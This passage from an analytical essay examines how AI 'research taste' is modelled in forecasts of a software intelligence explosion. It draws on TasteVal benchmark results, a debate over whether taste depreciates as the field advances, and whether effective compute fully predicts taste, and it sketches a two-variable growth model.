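|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
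| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Taste raises g in every row, but g exceeds 0.154 only for the fully automated companies. When humans take a third of spending, the remaining two thirds have to produce the whole gain. Taste can contribute at most 0.10, if all of that money goes to experiments. AI workers can contribute up to 0.20 if γ is 0.3, so the company has to spend heavily on them and little on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the condition then holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and never when experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

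No AI company publishes how it divides its research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Together, these figures would put experiments at roughly 60% of spending, twice the limit. A company that still divided its money this way would not reach self-sustaining acceleration, even if taste improved at the recent rate measured with TasteVal.

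## Is research taste a general skill or knowledge gained from experiments?

The AI Futures Model and the forecasts based on TasteVal both assume that taste improves as general capability rises. In the model, AI taste depends on effective compute alone, so an AI trained with more of it has better taste even if nobody has run a new experiment. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in science and AI, objected to this in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. He thinks taste is closer to knowledge that researchers gain from experiments and that goes out of date as their field advances. If he is right, a company can't count on better taste unless it also runs more experiments or learns more from each one.

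### Taste that goes out of date

Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* (2025) describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Someone who has trained hundreds of small language models, for example, knows which changes to the training data tend to matter at that size. Much of this knowledge may still hold for a model ten times larger, but probably less of it for one a thousand times larger. An AI could pick up some taste from textbooks, lab notes and interviews with experts, but that would be a one-time boost that would also go out of date.

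Sourbut compares research taste to capital that depreciates, and expects it to depreciate especially fast in AI. He guesses that it is "basically gone" after about three orders of magnitude of progress, though he admits he has very little evidence for this.

The following equation is only an illustration of the objection, and neither Sourbut nor the modellers use it:

dT/dt = q × X − δ × u × T

T is taste and X is experiment throughput, as before. Learning efficiency, q, is how much taste an AI gains from each experiment. The speed of progress, u, is measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute per year, and δ is the rate at which taste is lost per order of magnitude. If "basically gone" means that 5% of taste is left after three orders of magnitude, then each order of magnitude leaves 37% of what was there before, and δ is about 1.

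Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year (u = 1), and q × X is also 1. Taste then stays at 1, because the AI gains as much taste as it loses. Now suppose the company buys chips for much larger training runs, which speeds up progress without adding any experiments. The table shows what happens to taste.

| Speed of progress | Throughput × learning efficiency | Taste after six months | Taste eventually |
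|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the AI Futures Model, the same purchase of chips would improve taste.

The objection also changes the condition for a taste-only singularity. There, better taste speeds up progress while throughput stays fixed, so taste also wears out sooner. In the model's equation for software efficiency, S, the growth rate is proportional to T × X / S^β. Let learning efficiency rise in proportion to S^n. Combining the two equations, with training compute fixed, taste settles into growing in proportion to S^((n+β)/2), and the growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to

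S^((n−β)/2)

Progress accelerates only if n, which nobody has measured, is greater than β. With the December 2025 median for β, learning efficiency would have to slightly more than double each time software efficiency rises tenfold. The depreciation rate δ affects how good taste is, but not whether progress accelerates. This fits Sourbut's view that the most important unknown is how much research it takes to make AI learn more from each experiment.

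One of the modellers replied to Sourbut that adding this distinction "probably wouldn't change the results much". The illustration partly supports this, since taste still follows a power law, and setting n to 0.18 would exactly reproduce the December model's rate of taste improvement. But the modellers estimated that rate from AI's history on other tasks, and skill at a task like chess doesn't become outdated, because the rules stay the same. Sourbut answered that the whole model is, to a first approximation, a model of exploding research taste. He hadn't run the model, but he was 90% sure that not much would happen if taste stayed fixed.

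TasteVal can't measure depreciation either, because old and new models face the same eight tasks, but its trend allows a rough worst-case estimate. Taste has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points. Taste on the fixed tasks therefore rises 9.6-fold with each tenfold rise in effective compute. If 63% of that taste became useless each time and new experience replaced none of the loss, taste would still rise 3.5-fold, or double every 8.2 points. The threshold for a taste-only singularity in the previous section was one doubling per 9.2 points, so depreciation at the rate Sourbut guesses would use up most, but not all, of the margin in TasteVal's recent trend.

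### Whether taste carries over to new problems

Broad training might give an AI taste that works on problems it has never seen. Sourbut accepts that some principles of good experimentation, such as planning for novelty, carry over between fields. But he thinks that nobody masters a field without experience in it, and that experts almost always need time to become familiar with a new one.

TasteVal gives some evidence that taste carries over to new tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and required that no solutions exist online. Opus 5.5 did better than their experts, who had directly related research experience and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours on the relevant literature before starting. However, researchers have written extensively about small experiments of this kind, so a model could have learned a lot about them from published work. Sourbut's objection applies mostly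 to experiments at the largest scale, where there is little published experience to learn from.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* makes a different case for taste as a general ability. Human brains differ very little, yet some people have far better research taste than others. This suggests that research taste is far from its limit, even among brains of about the same size and structure. If so, developers should be able to keep improving AI taste directly.

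This is good evidence that research taste depends on more than experience. But the best researchers may just learn the most from each experiment, which means a higher q in the equation above. In that case, the argument would show that learning efficiency could rise a lot, not that a better mind can do without experiments.

### Learning from every copy

AI systems can also share experience much more completely than people can. One reply in the comments on Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where Sourbut raised his objection, gave an example. If advancing the frontier by one step takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might experience 10 of them, whereas an AI could learn from all 1,000.

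In the illustration, taste rises with the square root of learning efficiency when throughput is fixed, because better taste also speeds up depreciation. Learning from 100 times as many experiments would therefore improve taste about tenfold. This gain would happen only once, because an AI that already learns from every experiment can learn from more only by raising throughput.

The real gain would probably be smaller. As Sourbut pointed out, people in the same company already learn a lot from each other's work. Current training methods also seem to need far more examples than people do, though he thinks this may be changing as models get larger.

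Another reply was that a software intelligence explosion requires only experience of AI research. This seems right, and it limits the objection considerably. AI systems can run AI experiments on a company's own chips, all day and in parallel, while experience in chemistry requires laboratories and equipment. Sourbut still doubted whether enough of the experience would come from work at the frontier. Large experiments take too much compute to run in the same numbers as small ones.

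### Thinking in place of experimenting

An AI could make up for missing experience by thinking longer about what to try. Sourbut suspects that the benefit shrinks quickly. In *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, he considers an AI that generates k proposals and picks the best one. For a wide range of distributions of proposal quality, the expected quality of the best is at most

(ln k + ln M(t)) / t, for any positive t

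where M(t) is the average of e^(t × quality) for a single proposal. If quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, choosing the best t turns this into σ√(2 ln k).

The best of 10 proposals is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 100 is about 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before. These gains also assume that the AI can tell which proposal is best, which itself takes taste.

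The bound doesn't hold if a few proposals are vastly more valuable than the rest, and an AI that improves a proposal step by step might do better than one that keeps starting again. But if proposals vary only moderately in value, choosing the best from a larger number adds little. If each standard deviation multiplied a proposal's value by 1.525, as it does for human taste in the December model, the best of 10 proposals would be worth roughly 2 times a typical one, the best of 100 roughly 3 times, and the best of 1,000 roughly 4 times.

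Jaffe and Sherburn tested extra thinking directly by changing Opus 5.0's set-up so that it couldn't sit idle until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as Opus 5.0 at its normal maximum setting, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18. The total cost rose by 53%. The efficiency gain equals about 1.4 months of progress at TasteVal's recent rate.

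The interval includes zero gain, but the result fits the larger difference between Opus 5.0's lowest and highest reasoning settings. Thinking can probably replace some experiments. With extra thinking, Opus 5.0 often wrote numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping a run early. It also searched the literature much more widely, so part of the gain may have come from other people's experiments, which would fit Sourbut's view. Four settings with wide intervals are too few to show whether returns are logarithmic.

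### Predicting results

If taste is a sense of which experiments will be informative, an AI with good taste should be able to predict the results of many experiments, and could then skip them.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. The models saw descriptions of the task and the experiment, and could look up earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. To measure error, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the gap between the predicted and actual scores by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, and capped the result at 2.

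| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same as the last score | 0.608 |
| Same as the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Halfway from the last-score rule to the noise floor | 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor is the error a perfect forecaster would still make, because repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The best models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and the floor. The true share may be slightly higher, since the estimate of the floor leaves out variation from different ways of coding the same experiment.

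So models can partly predict the results of experiments, but they still have to run most of them. Their prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier has grown much faster, so either a small improvement in prediction saves a lot of compute, or most of the recent progress on TasteVal came from other skills, such as designing better experiments or using the whole budget.

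The test doesn't separate general skill from experience, because the models could draw on both their training and the earlier results. Researchers could repeat it without the earlier results and see how much worse the predictions get. To estimate depreciation, they could have one model predict the results of experiments at several scales, from those common in its training data to much larger ones, and measure how quickly its advantage over the simple rules disappears.

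### Coding and taste as one range of skills

Kwa, whose own model leaves taste out, suggested that coding and taste might be the two ends of a continuous range of tasks, from small to large. Fixing a bug is at one end and planning a year of research is at the other. Tasks such as deciding how to test a program, or which of two experiments to run first, are in between.

The AI Futures Model has to divide this range into coding and taste somewhere. In the earlier example, doubling coding labour raised research effort by 12%, while doubling taste raised it by 100%. If an AI becomes twice as good at a skill in the middle of the range, such as noticing that a run is going to fail, the forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the modellers count that skill as coding or taste.

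The modellers would also have to guess less with a continuous range, because they could derive an Automated Coder's taste from the size of the largest coding projects it can complete.

TasteVal's results fit Kwa's suggestion fairly well. The compute multiplier follows general capability closely, with an R² of 0.95 when separate trends are fitted before and after GPT-5.2. The faster growth since then could mean that models had mastered the smaller tasks and were starting on the larger ones, though the diminishing returns discussed earlier would also explain it. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of Opus 4.8 with and without a separate Coder shows that the work can be divided, but not that the two halves need different abilities.

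*Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* argues against treating the length of a task as a single scale. It proposes three factors that can change independently: how well an AI judges its own progress, how much it improves on that judgement by exploring, and how far later training can still change it. These differences are meant to explain why models have improved steadily at coding and proving theorems but lagged in long-term research taste.

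Sourbut's account suggests another reason progress might be uneven along Kwa's range. An AI can finish a hundred one-hour coding tasks in the time it takes to finish a single hundred-hour project, so large research projects provide far fewer lessons, and those lessons go out of date sooner. Coding and taste could therefore draw on the same ability and still improve at very different rates.

A direct test would compare the TasteVal scores of models that are equally good at coding. If the scores were nearly equal, a separate variable for taste would add little to the forecast.

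## Does a separate taste variable show that effective compute is incomplete?

People who call effective compute incomplete may mean that it misses some of what AI can do, that it doesn't determine how productive a company's research is, or that it doesn't determine how fast the company's AI improves. All three claims are true in a broad sense. The separate taste variable in the AI Futures Model could be read as an admission that effective compute doesn't capture everything that drives self-improvement, but the last two claims would be true even if nobody had modelled taste. It is harder to say whether two AIs with the same general capability can have different taste.

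### Three claims

The claim about capability is true of any single number, because two models can get the same score while one is better at mathematics and the other at languages. This matters for takeoff only if such differences also affect AI research.

The claim about research productivity is true simply because companies can have different amounts of experiment compute. Suppose two companies have identical AI and equally good staff, but one has four times as much experiment compute. With the parameters from the earlier example on doubling each input, that company gets 78% more research effort. Davidson's 2023 model already treated experiment compute as a separate input, even though it had no taste variable. The claim is more interesting if both companies have the same chips and staff, because then any difference in productivity would have to come from their AI.

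The claim about the speed of self-improvement follows from the equation for software efficiency, in which the growth rate is R / S^β. Suppose company A has training compute of 10 and software efficiency of 1, while company B has training compute of 1 and software efficiency of 10. Both have an effective compute of 10, so in the model their AIs code equally well and have equal taste. But with the same research effort, A's software efficiency grows 10^0.315 ≈ 2.1 times as fast as B's, because B has already found many of the easier improvements. Kokotajlo's suggestion that a late takeoff might be very fast relies on the same effect, which would remain if taste were removed from the model.

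### Two channels from one number

In any one run of the AI Futures Model, effective compute determines AI taste, because the simulation draws the parameters once and then keeps them fixed. Lifland told AXRP that the simplified version of the model has "just some translation of software efficiency to research taste".

The same is true of coding ability, which also depends on E. If the company's human staff and experiment compute K are given, research effort is

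R = T(E) × X(L(E), K)

The modellers could multiply this out into one function of E and K, delete the taste variable, and get the same forecasts. Taste is therefore a second channel through which effective compute affects research. The model also has a variable for the share of coding tasks AI can do, but that isn't evidence that effective compute leaves out coding.

Modellers still have good reasons to keep the channels separate. Experiment compute soon caps the gains from faster coding, but not the gains from better taste. The two channels also rest on different evidence, so modellers who learn something new about taste can revise that part without changing the rest.

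The modellers also correlated the two channels across simulations. If the correlation were perfect, the taste slope would add no uncertainty of its own. They evidently think that the two skills have a lot in common, but that knowing how fast one improves isn't enough to predict exactly how fast the other does.

### Reasons to think one number isn't enough

The same effective compute gives different taste under different parameters. For example, suppose an AI scores 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than it needs to match the median researcher. Ignoring the upper limit, its taste is about 8 with Lifland's August parameters and about 15 with Kokotajlo's.

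This is weaker evidence for a concession than it looks, because Lifland and Kokotajlo could both believe that a single curve relates taste to capability and disagree only about how steep it is. The model simulates one leading company, whose AI systems all lie on the same curve. Taste would be an independent quantity only if the curve differed between AI systems that exist at the same time, so that one developer's system had better taste than a rival's equally capable system.

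The choice of metric causes more trouble, because it makes little sense to call effective compute complete or incomplete without saying which metric defines it. If forecasters defined "equally capable" as "equally useful for AI research", two models with equal effective compute would be equally useful for research by definition, and taste could never add anything. If they use the ECI instead, whether taste adds anything becomes an empirical question.

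The modellers have become less committed to effective compute. In a discussion of the December version, one of them said they would like to interpret effective compute as abstract capability. In August 2026, when they began to display the ECI by default, they wrote that the idea of training compute as a single scalar that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

That concession is about whether one quantity of training compute can stand for everything that makes a model capable, not about taste. Switching to the ECI doesn't add a second dimension, because in the model the ECI and effective compute determine each other. The simulation therefore runs exactly as it would have with effective compute.

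They didn't explain in August why the idea had become fraught, but the computing power a model uses while answering is probably part of the reason. In December one of the modellers had compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on METR's coding tasks. GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take a human about 10 minutes, however much text it generated, while GPT-5 reached tasks that take more than two hours. Extra thinking can make up for a weaker model on short tasks, but no practical amount is enough on long ones, so no fixed rate converts thinking into training compute.

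Jaffe and Sherburn's results show the same problem for taste. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier ranges from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 2.11 in the set-up that makes it keep thinking between experiments, though the higher figure doesn't cover the full set of tasks. So one model's taste varies at least threefold with no change in its training compute. At the recent rate of one doubling per 4.6 ECI points, a threefold difference corresponds to about 7 points, or half a year of progress.

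Someone who wants to keep a single scale could treat each reasoning setting as a separate system with its own ECI. If the lower settings also score lower on general benchmarks, the ECI might still predict taste even though training compute doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report separate ECI scores for the settings, but this would be easy to check.

### Do equally capable models differ in taste?

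The most direct test of whether taste is a separate quantity is whether the ECI predicts it. So far, the ECI predicts taste well. Two straight lines, one before GPT-5.2 and one after, account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the compute multiplier.

Because the multipliers cover an 85-fold range, the remaining 5% still leaves a typical model off the line by a factor of about 1.35, as calculated from the published scores. That equals roughly two ECI points, or seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. If differences of this size are real, they could help one company against a close rival, but they would hardly change a several-year forecast.

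These deviations from the line may not be real. With only eight tasks, a model that happens to suit two of them will look as if it had unusually good taste. The ECI scores also contain errors. To find out, Jaffe and Sherburn could split the tasks into two halves and check whether the models above the line on one half are also above it on the other. If they are, those models have something that the ECI doesn't measure. If not, the scatter is mostly noise.

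The choice of models also makes the fit look better. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the lines only to models that were at the frontier when they came out, most of them from two companies that probably train for similar things. They plotted Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 but left them out of the fit. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but this question is better tested on models from developers with different priorities, such as a small model trained mostly on research tasks or a large one trained mostly for conversation.

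Adding a second number for taste might not be enough either. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both have a compute multiplier of 0.12, but GPT-5's final results are better, with a performance multiplier of 0.53 against 0.37. Kimi K3 has a slightly lower compute multiplier than Opus 4.7 (0.45 against 0.50) but a higher performance multiplier (0.89 against 0.75). The intervals are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, "taste" would be a summary of several skills and would have the same weakness as effective compute.

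### Can training improve taste alone?

Even if today's models all lie close to one line, developers might be able to move a model off it. The best evidence that they can comes from Tong and colleagues, who trained models to predict which of two papers would get more citations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved from 58.1% to 77.3% on this task. Its scores on five general benchmarks barely changed:

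| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging papers | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.3% | 29.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| Factual accuracy (SimpleQA) | 7.2% | 6.9% |

An index built from the five general benchmarks would have shown no progress. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the trained 3-billion-parameter model judges papers better than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model (72.8% against 63.5%), but scores only 37.0% on MMLU-Pro, against 69.3% for the larger model. The small model therefore has higher effective compute when measured by the judging task, but much lower effective compute when measured by general knowledge.

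Some of the improvement probably has little to do with judgement. Tong and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so a model that always chooses the first paper gets 0%. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 5.3%, far below the 25% that random guessing would score. Training such a model partly teaches it to ignore the order of the papers. Qwen3-4B started from a much better score, but some of its 19-point gain may have the same cause.

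What the models learned carried over to related judgements. Qwen3-4B also got better at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference, from 65.3% to 79.4%. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science papers, its accuracy in physics rose by 8.8 points. The version trained on all fields gained only 3.1 points on biology preprints, which were further from the training data. The model seems to have learned something, within limits, about how researchers receive papers in general.

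The study clearly supports the claim about capability, because a single general score didn't reflect a large change in a specific skill. It gives much less support to the claim that taste, as the AI Futures Model defines it, can improve on its own, because a model that predicts citations better doesn't necessarily choose better experiments.

A closer test would be to train a model on many small research projects, rewarding it for reaching good results with little compute, and then measure it on TasteVal. If its compute multiplier doubled while its ECI stayed the same, taste would have improved independently of ECI. If its ECI also rose by four or five points, the training would only have moved the model along the existing line relating the two. Developers would also need to check that the gain wasn't just from better coding, which is fairly easy because TasteVal uses a fixed Coder.

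If AI companies don't yet train directly for experimental taste, that would explain why the ECI predicts taste so well now. It would also mean that the ECI could stop predicting taste well once companies start training for it.

### A second dimension or a bent curve?

Taste started to rise much faster per ECI point at GPT-5.2, but this break doesn't show that taste is a second dimension. If every model with a given ECI has the same taste, then ECI determines taste, whatever the shape of the curve.

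Part of the break over time is due to general capability improving faster. The compute multiplier's doubling time shortened 4.7-fold when measured in months and 3.4-fold when measured in ECI points. Faster ECI growth therefore explains a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of 3.4 is a change in how much taste improves with each ECI point.

One explanation for the rest is that companies changed how they train models around December 2025, in a way that improved taste more than general benchmark scores. Taste would then depend on the training method as well as the ECI. Another explanation is that taste becomes more responsive to general capability above an ECI of 153.5, which was GPT-5.2's score. The diminishing returns discussed earlier could cause this change.

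Frontier models alone can't separate these explanations, because later models are nearly always more capable too, but weaker models released after December 2025 could. Suppose a developer used the newest methods to train a small model with an ECI of 145. If its taste were clearly better than that of older models with the same ECI, the training method would matter separately from capability. Capability would explain the bend if the small model's taste instead fit the older models' trend.

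A second fit by Jaffe and Sherburn slightly favours the bent curve. Instead of two separate lines, they fitted a single continuous line over time that changes slope at the break. This ruled out a jump at the break but hardly changed the recent doubling time, which had a median of 2.5 months instead of 2.7. A new training method that suddenly improved taste might have produced a jump, although one that developers introduced gradually would not.

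A bent curve would still be a problem for the AI Futures Model, because its formula assumes that each doubling of taste takes the same number of points, at least until taste approaches its upper limit. The modellers could fix this without adding another variable by letting the taste slope change with effective compute.

### A model with two variables

If taste can improve on its own, it needs its own growth equation. The following sketch is for illustration and adds one term to the existing relationship:

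growth rate of T = m × (growth rate of E) + h

Here T is the project's taste after AI has replaced all the human researchers. The new term, h, is growth in taste from training that improves taste without raising general capability. If h is zero, T is proportional to E^m, as in the AI Futures Model. Otherwise T also depends on how long the company has been training for taste, so two companies with the same effective compute can have different taste.

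To compare the forecasts, hold training compute and experiment throughput fixed, as in the calculation of a taste-only singularity. Let g be the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to T / S^β. The proportional change in g is then the growth rate of T minus β times g. Since the growth rate of T is now m × g + h,

dg/dt = g × (h − (β − m) × g)

With the December 2025 medians, β exceeds m by 0.067. The table shows how fast software efficiency grows later if it starts out growing tenfold a year.

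| Growth in taste from h alone | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times a year | 5.8 times | 3.7 times | No growth |
| Doubles every 4.5 years | 10 times a year | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Doubles every 2 years | 10 times a year | 24 times | 69 times | About 180 times |
| Doubles every year | 10 times a year | 250 times | 11,000 times | About 31,000 times |

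Real progress would hit some limit long before reaching the largest of these figures. But the table shows that a small amount of independent growth can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. It also shows steady exponential growth, which the taste-only calculation gives only if m exactly equals β. If β is larger than m, a constant h leads to steady exponential growth at a rate of h / (β − m), with no singularity. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates without limit even without h, and h only makes the acceleration happen sooner.

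The effect depends on how fast progress already is. If software efficiency were growing at ten times the rate in the table, h would also have to be ten times as large to keep that rate steady, so taste would have to double on its own about every five months. Taste training at a fixed pace would therefore matter more in a slow takeoff than in one lasting a few months.

But h might rise with T, because an AI with better taste would presumably also be better at designing taste training. Taste could then accelerate even with β well above m, unless taste training got harder just as quickly. No published estimate covers this.

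If taste is partly knowledge gained from experiments, the sketch is too simple. *Research is exploration* asks how the ability to learn from few examples improves with scale, and whether the improvement differs between models that developers retrain and models that learn from what they have just read. Forecasters would have much less data for estimating this than they have for the ECI.

A forecaster also could no longer rely on the ECI to tell how close a company is to a Superhuman AI Researcher. If taste training doubled taste every year, a company that had done it for two years would have four times the taste of an equally capable rival that hadn't. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling per 7.7 ECI points, the company would reach the taste required for that milestone at an ECI about 15 points lower than its rival would.

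The two versions differ most if a company or government decides to hold general capability at a fixed level. In the AI Futures Model, AI taste stops improving when effective compute stops rising. In the two-variable version, a company could keep training for taste, and its research could keep getting faster while its models' ECI stayed the same.
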